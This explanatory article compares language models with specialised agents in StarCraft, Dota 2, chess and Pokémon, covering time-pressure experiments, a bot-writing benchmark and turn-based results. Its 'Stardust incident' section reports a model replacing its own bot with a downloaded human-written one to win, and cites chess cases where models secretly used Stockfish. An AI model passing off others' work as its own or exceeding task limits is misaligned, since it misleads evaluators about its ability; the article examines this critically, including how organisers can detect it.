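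### Experiments that vary the time pressure

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in a simpler game, Street Fighter, in which two characters fight hand to hand. They made a small Qwen model faster but less exact by storing the numbers in some of its layers with 4 bits each instead of 8. Each version played against the original 16-bit model, which took about 349 milliseconds per decision.

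| Share of layers at 4 bits | Time per decision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0.0% |

The 200-millisecond setting did best, but with 40 matches per pairing, the first three rows differ by only three wins. The drop in the lower rows is far too large to be chance. Street Fighter accepts about five actions a second, so a model gains nothing by deciding in less than 200 milliseconds, and further compression only made its decisions worse.

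Decision quality mattered more relative to speed in a simulation of high-frequency trading that Kang and colleagues built for the same study than it did in Street Fighter. A model with 14 billion weights made a profit at 713 milliseconds per decision, while one with 7 billion lost money at 386. In StarCraft, speed helps in a fight, much as it does in Street Fighter, but a bad strategic choice can lose the match however quickly the player makes it.

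Wen and colleagues varied the time pressure in three small games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens so that the hardware would not affect the results. Depending on the setting, the game moved one step for every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens the model wrote, even if the model had not yet chosen an action. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

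An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 under the lowest time pressure and 0.05 under the highest. Its plans often suited a position that had changed by the time it acted. In one game, the agent's snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, and the outdated plan led the snake into a wall. An agent that answered quickly maintained its score under time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because it went for the nearest reward without looking ahead.

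Wen and colleagues then ran two models side by side in a system called AgileThinker. One reasoned continuously, and the other chose an action at every step after reading the first one's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the pressure rose. This division of labour is more useful than the one Codex used in Brood War, because the fast model always had access to the slow one's reasoning.

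The time pressure in these games was mild compared with that in StarCraft. At 50 tokens a second, the model would have 80 seconds per step even at the fastest setting. The reasoning agent still failed at that setting because it took longer than that.

Part of this weakness comes from training, because developers usually train language models on tasks that wait for an answer, such as programming and mathematics. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game. When they trained it on versions that waited for its move, it lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure, with the game updating every 50 tokens.

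They changed the training in three steps and tested each one on Snake. The scores below are from tests at the highest time pressure. The new task was a variant of Snake that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Familiar tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game runs in real time | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| New observations also arrive during the reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
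| Time pressure also rises gradually during training | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Training in real time made the largest difference. The second step deals with outdated information by letting the model revise its decision partway through its reasoning when a car appears. The third step helped a lot on familiar tasks but hardly at all on the new one.

A small language model can learn to reason usefully with an update every 50 tokens, which is one per second at 50 tokens a second. This is encouraging for real-time play, but Schneider and colleagues achieved it by training the model's weights on the games it would play, which made it more like AlphaStar. Their new task was still Snake, so the result doesn't show that a model trained this way would handle StarCraft any better.

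A simpler remedy is to reduce the amount of reasoning, though this works only for some models. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests whether models can keep their decisions up to date while a stream of text changes. At low reasoning settings, delay was the main limit on Luna, Terra and Astra. The system Jev was far less accurate than all three without a time limit, yet beat them when they were timed. With reasoning switched off, Terra was still 82% accurate without a time limit, and its timed score rose. Luna also became faster, but lost 46 points of accuracy, and its timed score fell.

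### Dota 2

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a language model playing a full match of Dota 2, so OpenAI Five's full-match results can't be compared with those of a general-purpose model.

The closest example is a small experiment in League of Legends, a similar game. *TLoL*, a developer's blog about AI for that game, describes Claude controlling a character without training for the game. Claude gave commands with some success and adjusted its play in response to feedback. It was held back by the wait for its first token and the time it took to write out its reasoning and chosen action. The developer did not report a score against an opponent, so the experiment shows only that a language model can operate such a game, not how well it plays.

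Dota 2 would probably suit a language model less well than StarCraft does. A StarCraft player can accomplish a lot through macro, where a delay of a few seconds often doesn't matter, but a Dota 2 player spends much of the match moving one hero, attacking and avoiding attacks. A model that took two seconds to reply would miss 60 frames, enough time for each of Berner and colleagues' networks to act 15 times.

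Some decisions in Dota 2 are not urgent, such as which item to buy next or which ability to improve. Players have written a great deal about both, so a language model should have learned something about them. OpenAI Five left these decisions, among others, to scripts. A language model would instead make them itself and need scripts or a fast specialised agent to move the hero. As in TextStarCraft II, that software would be partly responsible for any win.

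## Language models writing programs that play StarCraft

A language model can get around its slowness by writing a bot before the match, which then plays without calling the model again. Because the bot is an ordinary program, it can check the game and give new orders at each of Brood War's 24 updates a second.

A model that plays directly is too slow for kiting, for example, but it can write a short kiting rule for the Dragoon, a Protoss unit that shoots from a distance. Under this rule, a Dragoon shoots when its gun is ready and steps back when the gun is reloading and an enemy is close. The bot then applies the rule to every Dragoon for the whole match.

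A model that writes a program instead of playing directly has to anticipate what will happen in a match, turn its plans into working code, and use practice games to find where the code fails. This suits current models, which are much better at programming than at playing games. LLM Skirmish (2026) was a response to that mismatch. It is a five-round test in which models write code for battles in a real-time strategy game and can change it between rounds. According to its introduction, leading models could finish whole coding projects in one attempt but struggled to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave in Pokémon Red.

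In *I made a 'benchmark' where LLMs write code controlling units*, Miseri used a similar method in a much smaller game, where each side has nine units that can only move and shoot. Over ten rounds, each model wrote a bot, played it against one written by a person, and read a text review of the game.

### One hour to write a bot

People have entered Brood War bots in tournaments since 2010, according to a history by Memorial University. These bots connect to the game through BWAPI, a programming interface that reports its state and accepts commands. StarSkirmish Bench uses the same interface.

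McPheeters published its second edition, v0.2, on October 15, 2026. In it, nine models each had an hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. They started with a skeleton bot that could only gather resources, the source code of three simple demo bots, and two libraries, one for simulating fights and one for analysing maps. When the hour ended, the harness took whatever was in the model's folder, so the model had to keep its bot working throughout.

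During the hour, the model could play practice games and then read a summary, a transcript and its bot's own log. The transcripts covered when each side put up its buildings, how the fights went and how the economies developed. McPheeters sorted the practice opponents into five tiers.

| Tier | Opponents |
|---|---|
| S | Stardust, PurpleWave |
| A | BananaBrain, Locutus |
| B | Three mid-ranked human-written bots |
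| C | Three mid-ranked human-written bots |
| D | The three demo bots |

The top tiers contain some of the strongest human-written bots. In 2023, BananaBrain, Stardust and PurpleWave took the first three places at AIIDE, a yearly tournament for Brood War bots, winning 85%, 83% and 58% of their games (*AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot*).

Every StarSkirmish game is Protoss against Protoss, on one of three two-player maps. If both bots still have buildings after 60 minutes of game time, the bot with the higher score for destroyed units and buildings wins.

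Each model did five separate one-hour runs, producing one bot per run. Each bot played all 13 opponents 18 times each, six times per map, for a total of 234 games. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots, as a percentage.

### How good the bots were

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score by a clear margin, and GPT-6.1 Sol took second place. Three models were nearly tied behind them, with scores between 37 and 39: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, then Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Meta's Muse Wonder Full came seventh. Sol was much better value than Astra, at just over a tenth of the cost per run.

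A score of 38 may sound closer to the human-written bots than it is, because three of the 13 opponents are demo bots whose code the models could read. A bot that always beats those three gets 3/13 of the available points, or about 23, before it has won a game against anyone else. Its win rate against the other ten opponents would then be

(13 × 0.38 − 3) / 10 ≈ 19%

Against the strongest opponents, the models did much worse. A model's five bots played 18 games each against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, for a total of

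5 × 3 × 18 = 270 games

Astra, the best of the nine models, won 7% of these games, or about 19 of roughly 270. By the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a deficit of about 450 points. The gap is large, but people had refined the opposing programs for years, while Astra's bots were each an hour old.

Results varied considerably between runs of the same model. Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with nine for Astra's and eight for Opus 5.5's. With that spread over only five runs, Argon's average is uncertain by roughly 3 or 4 points, so its narrow lead over Opus and Fable is little evidence that it writes better bots.

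The hour is measured in real time, so a model's speed still matters somewhat. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy of a model could write at most 180,000 tokens, and reasoning leaves less time for practice games. But a 30-second pause uses less than 1% of the hour, whereas the same pause in a live match could lose the game.

### Practising against bots that win

The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest opponents best predicted its score. Astra, Sol and Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them. Fable was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

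Similarly, AlphaStar's default rule for choosing training opponents favoured those it usually lost to. DeepMind wrote that rule, while the language models in StarSkirmish chose their own practice opponents. An easy win gives the model little information about what to fix in its bot, so choosing hard opponents shows good judgement.

It's less clear how much of the higher scores came from this practice. With nine models, the same pattern could arise if the more capable ones both wrote better code and chose harder opponents. The early start is evidence against one version of this explanation, in which models moved to harder opponents once their bots could beat the weak ones. Telling Luna and Haiku to practise against the top tiers from the beginning would be a better test.

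The 13 bots that models practise against are also the 13 used to score them. A model that practises against Stardust can look for weaknesses particular to Stardust, and its bot may then score well without being much better at StarCraft. Reserving a few strong bots for the final games would show how much of the skill carries over to new opponents.

### Two editions, two rankings

Astra and Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place in the first edition, v0.1, which McPheeters published on September 26. Three weeks later, after most of the test had changed but with the same models, Astra was clearly ahead and Opus was in the group behind Sol.

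| | v0.1 | v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The same one for every model | Each company's own coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code |
| Reasoning setting | High | The highest each model offers |
| Opponents | 12 reference bots and the other models' bots | 13 reference bots |
| Score | Based on Elo, with the weakest demo bot at 0 and Stardust at 100 | Plain win rate |

Any of these changes could have helped one model more than the other. The harness alone can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which models explore unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning, even at a lower reasoning setting.

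In v0.1, StarSkirmish scores correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. In v0.2, they no longer followed Terminal-Bench 4.0, which they had tracked closely before. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full, for example, were near the top of Terminal-Bench but near the bottom of StarSkirmish. Scores also correlated only weakly with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with a rank correlation of 0.26 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

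StarSkirmish scores still correlated with scores on two other benchmarks, one with olympiad programming problems in C++ and one with unusual machine-learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that companies may be tuning their models for the best-known benchmarks, while scores on less popular tests of hard programming remain correlated.

That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. In addition, GLM 5.3, Grok 4.7 and MiMo V2.6 Pro took part in v0.1 but not in v0.2, and dropping models can weaken a correlation if those that remain are closer in ability. Running the old set of models under the new rules would help separate these explanations.

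### An hour against sixteen years

The time limit makes the comparison with human-written bots very uneven. *Steamhammer*, a bot with a version for the 2026 AIIDE tournament, descends from UAlbertaBot, which a University of Alberta group started in summer 2010. Its code is therefore the product of about sixteen years of work. A fairer standard for an hour's work might be Liquipedia's *Zerg Hell*, a bot that Daniel Maize wrote in about eight hours without any libraries, although it plays Zerg, so it couldn't enter an all-Protoss test.

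Other conditions made the models' task easier. They had the libraries and the demo bots' code from the start. They had to learn to play only one race, against opponents of the same race, whereas Steamhammer can play all three. They also played on only three maps, while bots at the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition played on ten. Maps can affect results considerably. In the 2023 tournament, Stardust won 90% of its games on one map but 71% on Destination, which StarSkirmish also uses. McPheeters acknowledges that real tournament conditions are much harder.

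The models' 7% therefore doesn't measure how well they would do with a week of work, or how well their bots would do in a real tournament. McPheeters wrote in September that the best models now benefit significantly from more than an hour, and planned editions with much longer runs. As of early December 2026, v0.2 was still the latest edition. The closest thing to a longer test was a live contest at the start of October.

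### The Stardust incident

On October 2, 2026, viewers watched bots written by Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 play each other and Pluto, a bot written by a person. Astra's bot kept losing to Pluto. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that Astra then downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and replaced its own bot with it.

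McPheeters noticed the swap and restored Astra's earlier code "so its not contaminated", then let it continue. A few hours later, he said Astra could beat top-tier bots. On October 5, Europa Press's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reported that Astra had only Pluto left to beat.

Astra does not seem to have beaten Pluto. On Sunday, October 4, McPheeters asked online whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and two hours later he wrote that "the answer was no" (Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026)). He didn't name the opponent in those posts, but it was probably Pluto.

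If Astra learned to beat top-tier bots within a few hours, that would be a large improvement on winning 7% of games after one hour. But "clear" could mean a single win against each bot or a majority over many games. The rollback may also have been incomplete. McPheeters' post mentions rolling back only the code, so if Astra had read Stardust's source and still had it in context, it could have reused the ideas without copying the files.

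Whether the swap was cheating depends partly on the instructions. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, describes the task as building a bot, not importing a finished one, and by that description Astra clearly broke the rules. The case would be less clear if the instructions had only asked for the strongest possible bot. Bot writers also often reuse code. Steamhammer openly builds on UAlbertaBot under a licence that allows it, and StarSkirmish supplies libraries. An organiser who wants to allow such reuse but forbid what Astra did has to specify how much of the final bot the model must write itself.

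Models have done similar things before. In 2025, researchers had language models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that some of them used Stockfish itself to choose their moves. OpenAI's testing had suggested that Astra would behave better. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that, when a task was difficult or impossible, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The StarCraft contest was a different setting, perhaps with less explicit limits, but what happened there is a reason not to treat the 0% as a general guarantee.

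The swap would have appeared in the win rate only as a sudden improvement. Stardust would have won many games under Astra's name, and a viewer who saw only the scores might have concluded that Astra had learned to write an excellent bot. An organiser therefore has to check where the code came from as well as how it plays. In v0.2, models have no internet access, so they can't download a bot, but they could still reproduce public bot code that they saw in training. Comparing the final code with known bots would still be useful for this reason.

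### Can a model that writes a strong bot play StarCraft?

A language model that writes a StarCraft program is arguably playing the game, because it makes the decisions before the match starts. In StarSkirmish, the model chooses the strategy and writes most of the rules for fighting, apart from what it takes from the supplied code, whereas in TextStarCraft II people wrote the fighting scripts. AlphaStar also learned before its matches, and its weights stayed fixed during them. If learning in advance is acceptable for AlphaStar, it seems unfair to hold it against a language model.

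The case against crediting a language model with its program's play starts with a comparison to human programmers. Nielsen wrote a bot that can control an army at machine speed, but nobody would conclude that he can do so himself with a mouse. The language model is in the same position because it takes no part in the match. If the opponent does something the code doesn't cover, the model can't use its general knowledge to work out a response. AlphaStar's weights were also fixed during play, but the network that had learned the game read the position and chose each action.

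Astra's record supports treating bot-writing and direct play as separate abilities. It came first in StarSkirmish and also won Brood War Bench, but Swerdlow judged its direct play there to be that of a beginner. Nobody appears to have matched Astra against a bot it wrote. The bot would probably win easily, because it would at least keep producing units while Astra was thinking.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the player. Someone who only wants to win games can reasonably count the model and its bot as one system, just as it makes sense to judge a programmer by what their program can do. But the bot's wins are not evidence that the model can handle a fast, unfamiliar situation as it happens, because that would require the model to make decisions during the match.

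The bot is the counterpart of AlphaStar, and the language model's role is closer to that of DeepMind's engineers. Seen this way, StarSkirmish tests whether a general-purpose model can build a specialised agent. In an hour, the best models can build a mediocre one, and they do it the older way, by writing rules. No StarCraft bot before AlphaStar had beaten a professional, so even if a model's bot matched the best rule-based ones, it might remain far below AlphaStar's level. A model with more time and computing power could instead train a network through self-play, which an hour of StarSkirmish hardly allows.

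Some tests fall between writing a bot and playing directly. In LLM Skirmish, the model can change its code after each of the five rounds, so it can respond to what its opponent did. A StarSkirmish bot can't be changed after the hour is over, so if it can't defend against an early attack, it may lose to that attack in all 18 games.

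## The same comparison in turn-based games

If speed alone held language models back in StarCraft, the gap between them and specialised agents should close in games where nothing happens while players choose their moves. Chess and Pokémon battles both work this way and have strong specialised agents, so they can be used to test this.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about both games, probably more than about StarCraft. If they still play much worse than specialised agents, the cause is unlikely to be slowness or a lack of information about the rules.

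### Chess without a clock

Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through millions of possible continuations. Leela Chess Zero learned through self-play. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses Leela as the upper reference point for language models and random legal moves as the lower one.

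A language model usually receives a chess position as a line of text in FEN notation, which lists the pieces and empty squares in each row. For example, "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. The model replies with a move such as "e2e4".

On the public ladder *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the model's input includes a text drawing of the board, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning, but no list of legal moves. The model has no set time limit. After an illegal move it may try once more, and a second illegal move loses the game.

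The ladder's ratings approximate those for slow games on Lichess, a free chess site, because the models play engines whose Lichess ratings are known. Two of these engines are versions of Maia, a network that learned to play like humans of a chosen level. Maia is specialised but deliberately not very strong. These were some of the standings on November 15, 2026:

| Player and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
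|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos (engine) | 2,357 | fixed | 64 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2,037 | 1,923–2,152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia-1900 (engine) | 1,816 | fixed | 262 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1,643 | 1,545–1,741 | 118 | 99.6% |
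| Maia-1100 (engine) | 1,628 | fixed | 537 | 100% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |

Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2,130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, about the level of a strong club player. Thirteen games leave a large margin of error. People might also do better against these models than the ratings imply, because a person can look for a weakness and keep exploiting it.

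Language models have improved quickly at chess. In *ChessArena* (2025), Maia-1100 ranked above every language model. On the ladder, 20 combinations of language model and reasoning setting now rank above it, though the two tests have different rules.

The best engines are still far ahead. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* mentions that Stockfish has passed 3,700 Elo. That rating comes from a different pool than Carbon's, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But even if Carbon's rating were 500 points higher in Stockfish's pool, its expected score under the Elo formula would be only about one point in 250 games against Stockfish.

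Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site, runs another comparison, the Game Arena, in which language models play one another. According to Chessdom, its first chess ranking, in August 2025, used text input, with no tools and no check on whether moves were legal, and had at least 40 matches per pairing. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top ratings (Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Google both runs the arena and makes those models, but Gemini models also lead the Lichess-based ladder. The arena's ratings only compare language models, so they can't measure the gap to an engine.

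### What extra thinking time buys

The ladder lists some models at several reasoning settings, so we can compare how the same model plays with more or less time to reason. Gemini 3 Flash scored 328 at its minimal setting, below the program that plays random legal moves. It scored 649 at low, 1,866 at medium and 1,755 at high. The cost per game rose from about 2 cents at minimal to $1.27 at medium.

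Gemini 3 Flash went from hopeless at chess to better than Maia-1900 when it could reason for longer, with no change to its weights. This is the best evidence in chess for the speed explanation. In a real-time game that forced it to answer at once, it would lose most of its chess ability.

GPT-5.5 gained much less from extra reasoning time. It scored 103 without reasoning and 523 at its low setting, then 464, 378 and 501 at the three higher ones. The differences among those four settings are within the margin of error, so extra time beyond the lowest setting seems not to have helped. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, reached 1,996 at its high setting. More time evidently helps only if a model has learned to use it well on this kind of problem.

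Epoch AI (2025) found a similar limit with chess puzzles. It gave models the position in FEN, and in December 2025 the best score was still below 40%. Time pressure can't explain that result, though newer models would probably do better.

### Legal moves and reading the board

Playing a whole game without illegal moves requires very high reliability. If each of a model's moves is legal with a probability of 95%, its chance of getting through 40 moves without an error is

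0.95^40 ≈ 13%

At 99.5% per move, the chance rises to 82%. Listing the legal moves in the prompt can therefore make a weak model look much better. In *ChessArena*, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, produced a legal move 74% of the time without a list and 98% with one.

Some of these failures have little to do with chess. About two-thirds of Doubao's failures without the list were replies that the software couldn't interpret. In one mode, the software couldn't interpret 51% of the replies from OpenAI's o3, while only 1.6% contained an illegal move. *Disentangling generalization and memorization* found badly formed moves in 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers but only 0.07% of GPT-4o's.

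*ChessBench* (2026), a short paper that lists Claude.ai as its author, concludes that language models fail to keep track of the board, because a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. This conclusion is doubtful. A model that only has to copy a move from a list should succeed almost every time, so a rate of 73% suggests that the prompt or format also caused errors. On the Lichess-based ladder, Claude Opus 4.1 gave legal moves 95% of the time without a list and without reasoning.

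By November 2026, the top models had almost stopped making illegal moves. Some of their weakness may still come from misreading positions, since a model that makes only legal moves can still miss a threat two moves ahead. The positions were also given as text, so these results don't show that a model can read a board from a picture.

### Practice or architecture

Another possible explanation is that language models use the wrong kind of network for chess. DeepMind tested something close to this in 2024 by training a transformer, the type of network that language models use, on chess alone. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move in a large set of positions. When it played, it scored every legal move and chose the one with the highest score, without looking ahead.

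*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) puts this network's Elo at 2,682, based on games against Stockfish at reduced strength. A version of Meta's language model Llama trained on chess reached about 2,630. The paper also cites an estimate of about 1,750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A network with a language model's architecture can therefore play at around grandmaster level after enough training on chess.

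The training data explains most of the difference, but that data included the results of search. Stockfish looked far ahead to produce the estimates, and the networks learned to reproduce them. A general-purpose model without that training has to work through the possible continuations in writing, which is slower and less reliable.

Training can also be too narrow. One smaller network, trained on games in which a strong engine always played White, had an estimated Elo of 2,000 as White but only 1,301 overall.

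Even modest chess training helps a small model. In *ChessArena*, a chess-trained version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters finished fifth when given a list of legal moves, ahead of GPT-4.1. Without the list, only 69% of its moves were legal, and all seven of its wins came from forfeits rather than checkmates.

General training can also greatly change a model's chess ability. On the Lichess-based ladder, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which continues a given text, is rated 1,643. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same family but tuned for conversation, is rated −500. The ladder doesn't isolate the cause of this gap, but a model can clearly learn a lot of chess from text and still fail to use it.

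### Pokémon battles

In the Pokémon games, a player catches creatures, trains them and sends them into battle while travelling through a large world. The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that ran from July to December 2025, gave specialised agents and language models the same tasks in two tracks, one for battles and one for the journey. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

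The battles took place on a private server running Pokémon Showdown, a free battle simulator. Each player has a team of six Pokémon. Both players choose their actions at the same time, usually from about nine options per turn. Much of the opponent's team is hidden, and damage is partly random. A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns.

The organisers supplied specialised agents trained on over 4 million reconstructed human battles and 18 million self-play battles. Their language models used an extended version of *PokéChamp*, a harness that combines a language model with minimax search. Minimax looks a few turns ahead and chooses the move that leaves the player best off if the opponent makes the best reply. The harness gives the language model the state of the battle as text, and the model evaluates the positions reached in the search.

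All the top entries used reinforcement learning or search. PA-Agent, a reinforcement-learning agent, won the final under the rules for the first generation of Pokémon games, 50–28. Foul Play, a search program, won the final under the ninth-generation rules, 50–14. It searches more than ten turns ahead on promising lines and infers hidden information, for example by using the damage from an attack to narrow down the attacker's statistics.

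This competition's results partly reflect speed, because the language models were under time pressure even though battles are turn-based. The usual limit is 60 to 90 seconds, and some language-model agents lost on time or switched to simpler methods when time ran short. In later tests, GPT-5.2 averaged 4,270 output tokens per turn, which would take 85 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

The organisers later added a ladder with almost unlimited time. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the language models there, ahead of GPT-5.2, while writing only 54 tokens per turn, which would take about a second. The best language model was therefore fast enough for the original rules, but Karten and colleagues still conclude that specialised agents far outperform language models in battles.

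The organisers' best specialised agent and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 71% on GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The scores don't show that the two are equally strong, because the agent played humans under the ninth-generation rules and Gemini 3 Flash played only other language models.

Ratings on the public Showdown ladder are closer to a common scale. *PokéChamp* with GPT-4o had a projected Elo of 1,300 to 1,500 there, while Foul Play peaked at 1,879. Under the Elo formula, Foul Play at its peak rating would beat a 1,500-rated *PokéChamp* about 90% of the time. This probably overstates the difference today, since a peak rating includes some luck and GPT-4o is an old model.

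The search harness helped weak models most. Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, had a GXE of 29% without the harness and 53% with it. Part of that skill comes from the search procedure, much as scripts handled part of the fighting in TextStarCraft II.

### The race to the first gym

The other track was a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, ending with a win over the first "gym leader", a strong opponent the player must beat to advance. The emulator, the software that runs the game, did not pause while an agent reasoned. Slow reasoning added to the finishing time but didn't usually cause a loss, because little happens in Pokémon while a player stands still.

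| Player | Method | Time (h:min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz | Network trained on scripts that a language model wrote | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| Average human | – | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys | Language model with a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a harness | 2:04:29 |

Of the 22 teams with valid entries, only six finished. Heatz is also an example of a language model helping to build a specialised agent. The model divided the route into goals and wrote a script for each. A neural network then learned to imitate the scripts and improved on them through reinforcement learning, finding shorter routes and skipping unnecessary battles. AlphaStar similarly learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, but it imitated human games instead of scripts.

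Deepest took longer than Heatz but used fewer actions, 649 against 1,608. It averaged about 11.5 seconds per action, and Heatz averaged 1.5. At Heatz's pace, 649 actions would take only 16 minutes, less than the top human needed, so the lower count probably reflects larger actions rather than better play. One action can contain many button presses, and Deepest had a tool that planned whole walks. Speed accounts for some of Deepest's deficit, but the number of actions isn't enough to determine how much.

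The harness mattered much more than the choice of language model. Without one, the models made essentially no progress, wandering around or getting stuck in conversations. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had tools for reading the game and finding paths, but they often lost track of their progress. Karten and colleagues' harness added separate agents for battles, puzzles and checking whether a goal was complete. With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, taking between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes.

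### Whole games, with less and less help

Over a whole Pokémon game, general-purpose models have got further than many specialised agents. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that completed an initial part of Pokémon Red. It had not learned to cut down the trees that block some paths or to solve the game's puzzles. The paper reports completing only that initial part, although Karten and colleagues credit this line of work with finishing the game.

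In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) describe such training as brittle, because agents often repeat the same actions or keep opening menus. They set smaller goals for their own system, such as leaving the player's house and winning the first battle against a rival. Rewards in Pokémon are far apart, and the journey has no opponent for an agent to train against, as AlphaStar had in its league. A language model can already roughly describe what the player is supposed to do.

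By early 2026, general-purpose models had finished Pokémon Red, Blue, Crystal and Emerald. The projects behind most of these runs froze the game between actions, so the models could think for as long as they needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 406 hours to finish Blue. Each project also supplied different help. As of mid-2025, by Karten and colleagues' account, it looked like this:

| Project | Information | Tools | Memory |
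|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screen image, location, walkable squares, team statistics | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Written summaries and the knowledge base |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Screen image, location, team statistics, money, colours of squares | Button presses, a small map the model built | Goal tracker and notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Screen image, positions of objects, properties of squares | Pathfinding agent, running code, tools the model made | Notepad and marked maps |

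These differences make it hard to tell how much of each result is due to the model. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that the Claude project was the best test of the model itself because its harness helped least. But that harness changed too. According to the discussion of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, one change for Opus 4.7 let it escape random battles in fewer steps, which saved context. Nobody knows for certain how earlier Claude models would have done with the new harness, because a full run is too long and expensive to repeat for each one.

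*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, a decision model that is not a language model, finished the game in under a week by choosing from lists of options, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. A list of sensible options removes much of the work of deciding what to do, so this run is weak evidence of what Jev can do alone.

In June 2026, Anthropic removed most of the help, and Claude Fable 5 still finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red. It used only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even when given helpful tools. Three months before Fable 5's run, Karten and colleagues had called vision a fundamental limitation, but Fable 5 could read the screen well enough to finish, at least in a game that waits for the player to act.

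Fable 5 used knowledge from its training text as well as vision. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu examined the model's reasoning in a similar run and found that it relied on information that was not on the screen. Fable 5 wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an item the player has to deliver, 141 turns before the game showed it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu attributes half of the model's fluent play to memorised walkthroughs. That share is a rough judgement, but the early mention of the parcel is hard to explain in any other way. The training text had supplied some of the guidance that earlier harnesses provided.

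Hu then cut the instructions further for Pokémon Sapphire, removing advice about taking notes and about how many times to press a button. Fable 5 played faster than it had in FireRed (Hu, in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*). The run took 2,000 decisions over 7 hours 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per decision. At that pace, about 310 frames of Brood War would pass between decisions.

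### What remains when the game waits

Games that a model has not read about show more clearly how much of its performance comes from the harness. *VISTA* (He, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a harness that stored every past image and let the model look at any of them again. On ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar environments, the model's score rose from 40.68 to 100, and it completed all 25 public games with 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. The weights were the same, so the model had been held back by its memory and its access to images rather than by its ability to work out a new game. Hidden games would be a stronger test, because a developer can tune a harness to public ones.

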